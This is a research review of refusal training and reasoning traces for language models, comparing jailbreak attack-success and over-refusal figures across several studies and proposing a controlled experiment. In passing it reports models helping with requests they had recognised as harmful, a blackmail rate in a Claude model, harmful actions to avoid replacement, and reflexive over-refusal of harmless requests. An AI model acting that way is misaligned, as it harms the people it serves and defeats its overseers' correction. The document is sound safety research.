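*R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that two distilled DeepSeek models could tell 50 harmful requests from 50 harmless ones about as well as ordinary chat models could. Yet these models complied with 80% and 83% of harmful prompts on average. Adding an instruction to decide whether each request was harmful before responding reduced compliance to 55% and 51% without further training. This test did not measure over-refusal, so part of the fall could be a greater tendency to refuse all requests, including harmless ones.

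Studies of models' internal states also distinguish recognizing harm from refusing. *SafeDepth* (2026) describes a test in which a model gave harmful answers to 62 of 200 harmful prompts even though its internal state had already marked those 62 as dangerous. *HARC* (2026) reports that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately in some layers, and suggests that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without removing the model's recognition of harm.

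Models also sometimes refuse harmful requests without recognising the harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested multimodal assistants and checked separately whether they understood what was wrong with each request. They refused 50.2% of harmful requests when they understood the harm and 24.4% when they did not. One model refused to help with secretly recording someone, then judged the request harmless when asked about it. That refusal looks like a learned reflex, which the elicitation hypothesis does not explain.

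### Safe answers among many samples

Repeated sampling gives another kind of evidence. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety Alignment*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 30,000 helpful examples and direct refusals of 5,000 harmful requests. They tested it on attacks unlike its training data, such as asking how people did something in the past. The table gives attack success rates in percent. When the model is sampled several times, an attack counts as successful only if every answer is unsafe. The last column shows a model trained on their reasoning traces.

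| Attack | Refusals, one answer | Refusals, best of 8 | Refusals, best of 64 | Reasoning traces, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Chat (collected jailbreak prompts) | 45.5 | 20.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Self Cipher (a supposedly coded exchange) | 58.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 50.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Persuasive rewording | 92.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 |

Sampling does not change the model, so the model could already produce the safe answers. Wang, Qin and colleagues conclude that the model had enough knowledge about safety and that refusal training had failed to bring out that knowledge consistently.

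But a safe answer can also occur by chance. If a model refused each request at random with probability p, an attack would succeed only if none of the N samples was a refusal, which has probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.05 and N = 64, this is about 4%, so a model that knew nothing about harm would appear to resist about 96% of attacks.

The model was evidently much more likely to answer some prompts safely than others. Persuasive attacks succeeded 64% of the time against eight samples. If every prompt had the same chance of a safe answer, attacks would have succeeded against 64 samples, or eight sets of eight, about 3% of the time (0.64⁸). The actual figure was 32%. The model may have recognised the harm in the prompts it answered safely more often, or it may just have reacted to their wording. Drawing 64 answers to harmless prompts would help to settle this, because a model that recognises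 harm should rarely refuse any of them. The researchers instead checked for side effects with coding, mathematics and tool-use problems.

### What the guidelines add

Wang, Qin and colleagues produced the reasoning traces by giving GPT-4o guidelines on how to reason, which they removed before training. GPT-4o was instructed to use several steps and lines of thought, reflect regularly, and give a safety score between 0 and 1. The guidelines did not list forbidden topics, so the large gains fit the elicitation hypothesis, although GPT-4o's traces could also have taught the student model what was wrong with particular requests.

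In an ablation on a smaller dataset, training on step-by-step reasoning alone hardly helped. Attack success on Jailbreak Chat was 30.0%, compared with 31.5% after refusal training. Adding reflection and the safety score to the traces reduced it to 11.0%, and also requiring the model to base its answer on the lowest score reduced it to 4.5%.

In one example, a model trained without that last requirement gave its reasoning a safety score of 0.0 and then explained how to organise a violent protest. Its reasoning identified the harm but lacked a step connecting that assessment to the verdict. That step is part of the trace's logical structure, not just its layout, although it adds no new facts about protests or violence.

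The training also seems to have taught a more general skill. When testing against PAIR, the researchers put a new guideline about fictional roles and scenarios before each prompt. Attack success on the 8B model trained with reasoning fell from 68% to 14%, while the refusal-trained model stayed at 96%. However, this guideline only made the model more cautious, so the test does not show whether the model would also become less cautious when a new rule permitted something.

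### A one-sentence assessment

R1-ACT trains models to make the harm assessment specified in the earlier instruction. Each harmful training example restates the request, adds a sentence from GPT-4o beginning "I think this instruction is", and ends with a fixed statement that no further consideration is necessary. The table shows results for the 7B and 8B models, in percent. The last column is average accuracy in mathematics and programming.

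| Training | Harmful prompts complied with | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 / 79.4 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 72.6 / 58.1 |
| Refusals without reasoning | 3.3 / 2.1 | 54.8 / 65.2 | 55.8 / 54.1 |
| Assessment, harmful examples only | 4.1 / 7.8 | 22.4 / 25.2 | 69.8 / 58.7 |
| Assessment, with 100 harmless examples | 17.1 / 9.8 | 69.6 / 88.0 | 69.5 / 59.8 |

Refusals without reasoning blocked the largest number of harmful prompts. The assessment preserved the model's ability in mathematics and programming, but it also made over-refusal much worse when every training example was harmful. In that data, the assessment always found the prompt harmful, so a model could learn to repeat that verdict without judging the prompt. The 100 harmless examples showed the model that the assessment could also find a prompt harmless.

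This suggests that the content of the assessment has to vary with the request. But In and colleagues did not report a version that combined the harmless examples with refusals that contained no reasoning, so the harmless examples might have helped just as much without any assessment.

Some failures also came from the model's assessment of the request, and eliciting that assessment doesn't help when it is wrong. The 7B model judged a request about generating chlorine gas harmless because the user called it educational, and judged a question about killing a Python process (stopping a program) harmful. Ri and colleagues retested R1-ACT on harder prompts and found that it raised over-refusal on all four of their models.

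### Traces without a stronger teacher

*ThinkSafe* tests the hypothesis more directly, because the model writes the reasons itself instead of getting them from a stronger model. It receives a prompt with an instruction saying that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then writes a trace and an answer. A classifier removes unsafe responses, and the same model trains on the remaining ones without the instruction.

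On Qwen3-8B, this reduced harmful responses to HarmBench from 35.1% to 9.1%, while refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved proportionally less, from 68.4% to 40.4%. This may be because a smaller model has less knowledge to bring out, or because it is worse at learning from the traces. In the retest by Ri and colleagues, over-refusal was no longer low on harder harmless prompts.

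Training Qwen3-8B on responses sampled with the hint lowered its average error rate over four safety tests from 19.6% to 4.5%. When responses were sampled without the hint, keeping only prompts on which all five responses were safe, the error rate after training was 21.3%. This strict filter mostly kept prompts that the model already handled well. The hint let the model train on requests it would otherwise have granted, using reasons it could already produce.

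The traces usually helped too. Removing them from the refusals raised the average error rate of the distilled 8B DeepSeek model from 19.1% to 33.7%, although it slightly lowered the rate for the smallest Qwen3 model. This comparison is only between having a trace and having none, so it does not show that the reasons in the traces had to be correct.

The *ThinkSafe* paper acknowledges that its approach assumes the model has knowledge from earlier safety training, which a base model may lack. "What the model already knows" may therefore include what that training taught it. Its content could still have been essential, even if the content of later traces mattered little.

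### Building safety in before fine-tuning

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, argue that models should learn safety as a capability alongside general reasoning. Mid-training comes after a model is pretrained on a very large body of text and before it is fine-tuned. The researchers used about 185,000 prompts, 23% of them unsafe. For each prompt, the base model wrote a document covering the relevant facts and likely consequences, followed by a trace and an answer. Mid-training on this material reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-4B from 34.1% to 6.6%.

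Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on the traces left attack success at 22.8%, the same as standard fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Mid-training on the same traces, without the documents, reduced it to 7.5%. The traces had the same content and format in both cases, so the way a model trains on them can make a threefold difference. The cause is less clear because the two stages can differ in more than their timing. For example, mid-training also trains the model to predict the user's prompt.

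The improvement lasted through further fine-tuning on general data alone, after which the mid-trained Qwen3-4B had an attack success rate of 7.6%. Two other methods that introduce safety data before fine-tuning resulted in rates of 14.5% and 17.3%, even though they used several times as much text. Zhao and colleagues see this durability as support for treating safety as a capability.

Durable safety could still come from knowledge the model already had. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the documents and traces, attack success before fine-tuning was 7.6%, slightly worse than the 6.6% when the model wrote its own. If missing knowledge were the main obstacle, a stronger teacher should have helped more. Fine-tuning the original Qwen3-4B on its own general-purpose traces, with no safety examples, also reduced attack success from 34.1% to 13.6%. Those traces followed the same pattern of considering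 intent, knowledge and consequences.

But this data is less fully self-generated than the data in *ThinkSafe*. Zhao and colleagues told the base model whether each prompt was safe and gave it a reference answer and a set of facts to use while writing, so the data could have taught it something new. Removing intent, knowledge or consequences from the material also made models less safe and less capable. This is evidence that these parts help, but removing them also shortens the text, and the researchers did not test false or irrelevant replacements.

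Their main results do not include over-refusal either. When they trained only on unsafe prompts, attack success fell to zero but over-refusal rose sharply. Some of the improvement in the main results could therefore come from the model refusing more often.

### Why imitating a good judge may not be enough

In *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, the student trained on DeepSeek R1's traces refused fewer harmful prompts than R1, even though its own traces were longer, averaging 4,729 characters compared with R1's 3,533. The paper attributes R1's better judgement to reinforcement learning. Model size probably doesn't explain the gap, according to the paper, because DeepSeek V3 is as large as R1 but scored 0.55, close to the student's 0.57 and well below R1's 0.77.

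That comparison is only suggestive, because V3 and R1 also had different training. The student has 32 billion parameters and R1 has 671 billion, so the student may have started with less knowledge. If so, the elicitation hypothesis would predict the same gap, since imitating R1's traces could bring out only what the student had already learned.

The paper also sorted traces from several models by how they treated the decision. When the trace contained an assessment of the request but treated the verdict as obvious, the model was right on 97% of harmless prompts but only 61% of harmful ones. When the trace covered both sides, the model was right on 81% of each. Weighing both sides may help a model detect disguised harm. But a model that has missed the harm will naturally treat the verdict as obvious, so this kind of trace could be a result of poor recognition rather than its cause.

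### Familiar harms and missing rules

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request only if it consults what it knows, with probability e, and that knowledge leads to the right verdict, with probability k. Its chance of refusing is then e × k. Under the elicitation hypothesis, safety traces mainly raise e, so corrupting their content should reduce refusals only where the original content also raised k.

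Counterfeiting is a familiar crime, so k might be 0.95 before training. If good and bad traces both raised e to 0.9, the model would refuse about 86% of such requests either way. For an arbitrary rule, such as the ban on explaining card tricks described earlier, k might be 0.05. Traces that stated the rule correctly might raise k to 0.9, while irrelevant ones would leave it at 0.05. With e at 0.9 in both cases, the refusal rates would be 81% and 4.5%. These numbers are invented, but a test limited to familiar crimes could miss a large effect of content in the same way.

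None of these studies tested that prediction. They mostly used recognised kinds of harm, and none compared correct with corrupted traces for both familiar and unfamiliar rules. *ThinkSafe* comes closest by acknowledging a limitation, but that limitation concerns models without earlier safety training, and the paper reports no experiment on them.

Bad content could also lower e, for example if the harm assessments in the traces have no bearing on the verdicts that follow. A model trained on such traces might recognise counterfeiting as a crime and still help, much as the model with the 0.0 safety score did. A drop in safety on familiar harms would therefore not refute the hypothesis by itself. An experimenter would also need to check whether the model could still identify the harm when asked directly.

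## Which experiment would separate content from format, and what would each result show?

To separate content from format, an experimenter would have to train copies of the same model on versions of one safety dataset that differ only in their reasoning traces, then test each copy on unfamiliar attacks, harmless prompts that look harmful, and rules that change after training. No published study appears to do all this, so the design below is a proposal. It needs all three tests because competing explanations of how traces work often predict the same attack success rate.

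### The closest existing comparisons

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares four kinds of training response: a fixed refusal, an arbitrary fixed string, a fixed explanation of a refusal, and natural responses written for each prompt. For each kind, it measures the gradient, which is the size and direction of the change training would make to the model. The fixed refusal and the arbitrary string both produced large gradients, in partly similar directions. The fixed explanation produced a smaller gradient, and the prompt-specific responses produced a much smaller one, in a direction almost unrelated to that of the fixed refusal.

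A stock explanation therefore seems to train a model differently from an explanation of the particular request. But these measurements describe a single training step, not a trained model's behaviour. The paper also notes that the measurements do not separate the effect of referring to the prompt from the effects of length and natural wording.

In the Anthropic paper *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues changed the reasons for a behaviour while keeping the examples of it identical. They trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second copy's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats, which expressed the preferences without indicating which reason applied. On new subjects such as art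 and transport, the first copy preferred cheaper items, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The result held across four training runs.

Stated reasons can therefore determine what a model learns from identical examples. However, the reasons came in documents before fine-tuning, not in traces. Both sets of reasons also fit the examples, so the experiment does not show what happens when the reasons are irrelevant or wrong.

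*MoralReason* (2025) varies the traces by providing reasoning from utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based ethics for 680 moral dilemmas. It reports that models trained on the first two frameworks followed them more closely on unseen dilemmas. But different frameworks can recommend different actions, so the right answer may change along with the reasoning.

### Eight versions of one dataset

The proposed dataset pairs similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to shoot a person and how to shoot a portrait. The similarity matters, since *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* found that 248 harmless examples built from the wording of harmful training prompts gave a much better balance between safety and over-refusal than about 22,000 ordinary instructions did.

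Each request has one answer, which stays the same in every version. The correct trace has five short steps and a closing sentence with the verdict. The steps cover what the user wants, what an answer would contain, which rule is relevant, whether the request meets the rule's terms, and whether the setting changes anything. The steps avoid words such as "crime", which would give the student a reason to refuse regardless of the rule.

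| Version | What the experimenter does | What this removes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Leaves the trace alone | Nothing |
| Steps shuffled | Puts the five steps in random order | Logical order |
| Swapped within verdict | Uses a trace from another request with the same verdict | Fit to the request |
| Swapped across verdicts | Uses a trace from a request with the opposite verdict | Fit to the request, and agreement between trace and answer |
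| Generic | Replaces the requested act with a vague phrase | Specific detail |
| Policy-irrelevant | Names a rule that does not bear on the request | The link between request and rule |
| Filler only | Replaces every word with dots | All meaning |
| No trace | Deletes the trace | All meaning and the extra tokens |

The experiment should alter traces for harmful and harmless requests in the same way. If it shuffled only the traces for harmful requests, the shuffling would reveal which requests were harmful. Deleting only those traces would create the same problem. *ThinkSafe* suggests that removing traces only from refusals may also disrupt a model's reasoning, because the model has to switch between thinking and not thinking. The no-trace version should therefore omit traces for all requests.

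Except in the no-trace version, every trace should also have about as many tokens as the correct trace for that request. Puduppully and colleagues give an example of such matching in their mathematics study, which included one random swap and another that matched the number of operations. Trace lengths should also be similar for harmful and harmless requests, or a long trace could become a sign that a request is harmful.

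Shuffling whole steps is better than shuffling words. Five steps can appear in 120 orders, so a random order adds only about ln 120 = 4.8 to the trace's total training loss. Fifty different words in random order would add about ln 50! = 148. The student would then spend much of its training trying to predict random word order, and a poor result might reflect that difficulty instead of the missing logic.

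The order of steps may matter less in safety reasoning than in a proof. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) had models consider rules about behaviour, then rules about safety, and then revise the whole response. Reversing the first two steps made little difference, but moving the revision to the start gave weaker results. The experiment involved no training, so it is only weak evidence about what a model would learn from shuffled traces.

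### Swaps that leave information behind

Refusal rationales resemble one another, so swapping traces between requests with the same verdict may change very little. If 60% of the harmful requests concern crime and the rest divide evenly among seven other categories, a random swap would keep the same category 38% of the time (0.6² + 7 × 0.057²), and many of the new traces would still cite the right rule. The experimenter could avoid this by swapping within and between categories separately.

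It would also help to measure how much a swap removes before training. A reader or another language model could see a correct trace beside two requests with the same verdict and guess which request the trace came from. If the guesses were right only slightly more than half the time, the traces would contain too little content specific to a request for the swap to be a fair test.

Swapping across verdicts makes the trace's verdict always wrong, which is as informative as a verdict that is always right. If every harmful request comes with a trace that ends in helping, the student could learn to write "I can help" and then refuse. An additional swap that ignores verdicts would solve this. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the borrowed verdict would match the answer about half the time and so carry no information about it.

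Irrelevant rules can still convey information in the same way. If every fraud request cites the harassment rule, the student may treat "harassment" as another name for fraud. The experimenter should therefore choose the wrong rule at random for each request, and choose again on each pass through the training data, so the student can't memorise the pairings.

### When the trace announces the verdict

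The trace's closing sentence is a more serious problem. When a trace ends with "I must refuse", the refusal is easy to predict whether the earlier steps concern counterfeiting, harassment or nothing at all. *RAPO* describes the judgements in a trace as context that steers the final answer, much as examples in a prompt would. Several damaged versions of the trace could do well because they all keep this sentence.

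The experimenter could measure the effect of the closing sentence by making each of the eight versions with and without it, which gives 16 training sets. The most useful comparison would be between a correct trace and a row of dots, both followed by the same verdict. If the two students performed equally well on every test, the five reasoning steps would have had no detectable benefit over the dots.

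Even with the sentence removed, a judgement that the request falls under a prohibition still implies a refusal. But removing all such judgements could also remove useful content, since *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* found harm assessment to be important.

An alternative is to write traces that give arguments for both verdicts before choosing one. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) trains safety classifiers this way and compares them with classifiers trained on simpler reasoning or none. The full method gave the best result in 8 of 12 tests outside the training domain, but it also changed the training objective, so the result can't be credited to the two-sided traces alone. In the proposed experiment, words such as "harmful" and "harmless" would appear in every two-sided trace, so their presence would no longer reveal the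 verdict.

### One set of examples, two possible rules

A student can learn a new rule from the verdicts alone. If every request for a card trick in the training data is refused, the student will probably refuse card tricks whatever the traces contain. A better test would use examples that fit two rules, as the cheese preferences did, so that only the traces show which rule applies.

Suppose every forbidden request in the training data asks for a card trick that hides a card, and every permitted request asks for a coin trick that hides nothing. In one set of traces, the rule forbids card tricks. In the other, it forbids tricks that hide an object. The prompts and answers are the same in both sets. After training, the experimenter asks for a coin trick that hides a coin and a card trick that hides nothing.

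| Test request | Traces said "no card tricks" | Traces said "no hidden objects" |
|---|---|---|
| Coin trick that hides a coin | Help | Refuse |
| Card trick that hides nothing | Refuse | Help |

If the students followed this pattern, the content of the traces would have to be the cause, because neither set is damaged and so neither is harder to read or learn. This comparison would be a useful addition to the eight versions, because a corrupted trace can reduce performance just by being strange.

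### Three kinds of test

"Unseen attacks" should mean new kinds of disguise, not just new requests in familiar disguises. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) trained models on trick questions and found that this improved their resistance to jailbreaks in most settings. Its theory links the improvement to overlap between the surface changes in training and test prompts. So if the training data includes role-play, the experimenter should exclude it from this test.

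Kutasov and colleagues report that training on situations similar to the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

The test prompts should also include attacks that succeed or fail for different reasons. Some should hide the harm, for example by encoding the request, while others should state it openly and press the model to comply. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that their safety-related opening gave limited protection against strong jailbreaks. They suggest that such attacks change the model's assessment of whether a request is harmful, and that the opening helps only when the model has recognised the risk.

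Some harmless prompts should resemble the attacks in both layout and wording, to reveal whether a model refuses every role-play prompt. To test how a model responds to changed rules, an experimenter would measure the difference described earlier between its refusal rate when a rule forbids a request and when the rule permits it. The benchmark in *Reasoning over Boundaries* scores responses against rules written for each scenario, so the experimenter could adapt it by reversing one rule at a time.

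The starting model matters as well. Running the experiment on both a base model, like those Kim and Kim used, and a safety-trained model would show whether the traces matter less when the model has already learned about safety.

### How many prompts and training runs

Small tests can easily produce misleading differences. The 7B model that Zhang and colleagues trained on short traces gave unsafe responses to 2 of 50 plainly worded harmful questions (4%), compared with 6 of 50 (12%) after training on checklists. If the two models were equally safe and the eight failures fell between them at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time.

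To find a reliable sample size, suppose that the true attack success rates are p₁ = 5% and p₂ = 10%, with an average p̄ of 7.5%. The number of prompts needed for each model is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. This requires about 435 prompts per model. Each prompt should come from a different question, because a model that fails on one wording of a question is likely to fail on its other wordings.

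This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent samples, but all the models would answer the same prompts, so the experimenter could compare them prompt by prompt. If the weaker model failed wherever the stronger one did, plus on another 5% of prompts, about 155 prompts would be enough. If their failures were unrelated, comparing them this way would not reduce the number of prompts needed.

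Testing seven damaged versions against the correct one also creates seven chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% threshold by seven is a simple, cautious correction, and it raises the number of prompts needed per model to about 690 under the independent calculation.

Testing on more prompts cannot remove the variation between training runs. In the maze study described earlier, training from a different starting point changed one swapped-trace score by almost eight points. If safety scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the difference between one run of each version would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Averaging five runs of each version would reduce this to 1.9 points.

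Five runs on each of the 16 training sets would produce 80 models per starting model. That is a lot, but Ross and colleagues trained more than 700, with five or ten runs in each setting. An experimenter with less computing power could begin with the correct, policy-irrelevant and filler versions, each with and without the closing verdict.

Training settings can create false differences too. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ substantially increased attack success. A learning rate chosen for correct traces might be too low or too high for shuffled ones. Ross and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately in each setting. The proposed experiment should also tune it separately for each type of trace, using prompts that do not appear in the final tests.

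The amount of data may also change the answer. In a test of whether models would take harmful actions to avoid being replaced, Li, Wichers and colleagues found that teaching the principles before fine-tuning helped most when there were few fine-tuning examples. With up to 80,000 examples, ordinary training on traces worked about as well for one model, and both methods brought the rate of harmful actions close to zero. An experiment at only one size could miss or exaggerate an effect of content.

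Finally, the experimenter has to check the judge that labels each response. Kim and Kim compared their automatic judge's labels with human labels and obtained a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Even a good judge's errors can distort the measured attack success rate when attacks rarely succeed. If a judge mistakes 3% of refusals for compliance, a true rate of 5% would be measured as nearly 8%.

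### What five explanations predict

For each explanation, the table gives the result we would expect if that explanation were complete. "Readable" versions have a trace written in words, as opposed to filler or no trace.

| Explanation | Unseen attacks | Borderline harmless prompts | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format habit: the student learns to write tidy safety talk and then refuse | All well-formed readable versions resist attacks about equally; filler and no trace do worse | Over-refusal rises as attack success falls | No version follows new rules better than before training |
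| Extra computation: added tokens give the student room to work | Filler matches correct traces; no trace does worse, mainly on disguised requests | Filler and correct traces both beat no trace | Filler and correct traces both beat no trace |
| Verdict cue: the student learns from the stated decision | The closing verdict helps even after filler; the other steps add little | Versions whose stated verdict matches the answer score alike | Little improvement in any version |
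| Elicitation: traces prompt the student to use what it knows | Most readable versions work on familiar harms, unless the trace contradicts the answer | Over-refusal stays low in the versions that work | Little improvement from any version |
| Learned rules: the student learns what the rules say and how to apply them | Correct traces do best, especially where the rule is new to the model | Correct traces cause the fewest needless refusals | Correct traces improve rule-following more than irrelevant ones do |

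Format habit and elicitation predict similar results on attacks but different results on harmless prompts. A student that has only learned to refuse after safety talk should refuse more prompts of every kind, while one that uses its own knowledge should still answer a question about shooting a portrait. Training on algebra traces with the same layout but no mention of safety could also help separate the two explanations.

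Some evidence already points to format habit. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that removing formatting templates made safety-trained models resist fewer attacks, even though the user's instruction stayed the same. The proposed experiment could repeat this test on every version. It should also test mathematics without the templates, since an unfamiliar format might make a model worse at everything.

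More than one explanation can also be true. A student might rely on the closing verdict for plain requests, use the extra tokens for encoded ones, and learn the content of an unfamiliar rule. Different kinds of prompts would then produce results that match different rows, so the experimenter should report the results for each kind separately.

### Inferring judgement from the scores

If attacks succeeded equally often against both students, the content of the traces could still have affected over-refusal. Even if over-refusal were also equal, both students might have good judgement that they learned before the experiment.

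A small test could also miss a real difference. If two models each failed on about 5% of 435 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 2.9 percentage points in either direction. To claim that two versions are equivalent, the experimenter would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters, and then show that the interval excludes differences that large.

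The traces that the students write at test time need checking too. A student trained on irrelevant rules might still write relevant ones. The question-answering models described earlier sometimes did something similar, quoting the right fact after training on wrong ones. In that case, equal scores would show that the student could recover from bad training content, but not whether it could decide without good content in its trace.

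Correct traces could outperform damaged ones without having taught judgement. The damaged traces might have harmed an ability the model already had, while the correct ones left it unchanged. Comparisons with the untrained model and the no-trace version would reveal this. Correct traces might also be easier to learn from because they resemble text the model would normally write, which is one possible explanation for the small gradients in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*.

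Thoughtful traces would not settle the question either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models on moral dilemmas and found that nearly all used the language of advanced moral reasoning, regardless of size. In some models, the stated reasons did not match the chosen action. The paper proposes dilemmas in which the most impressive moral language supports the wrong action. A safety version could pair an eloquent but irrelevant principle with a plain rule that decides the case.

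A trace can suggest more understanding than the model has, as an example from Puduppully and colleagues shows. They trained models on traces with no unnecessary steps, and the models seemed to plan, because they calculated only the quantities needed for the answer. When every training trace instead calculated all the quantities in the problem, the share of the models' traces without unnecessary steps fell from 99.9% to 40.2% on problems with 15 operations.

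They also changed the question at the end of a problem and kept the rest of the text. On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and nearly all the extra steps belonged to the original question. In a version with more irrelevant information, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most traces still adapted to the new question, but the original results could not have shown how often traces would fail to adapt.

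To apply the same method to safety, an experiment can change a rule while keeping the request fixed. The strongest evidence that a student has learned judgement would be that it changes its verdict when the relevant rule changes, keeps it when an irrelevant rule changes, and does both more reliably after training on correct traces than after training on damaged ones. Even this would show only that the student can apply the kinds of rules tested. A student that handles card tricks correctly might still misjudge a request where two rules conflict or where the harm depends on facts it lacks.
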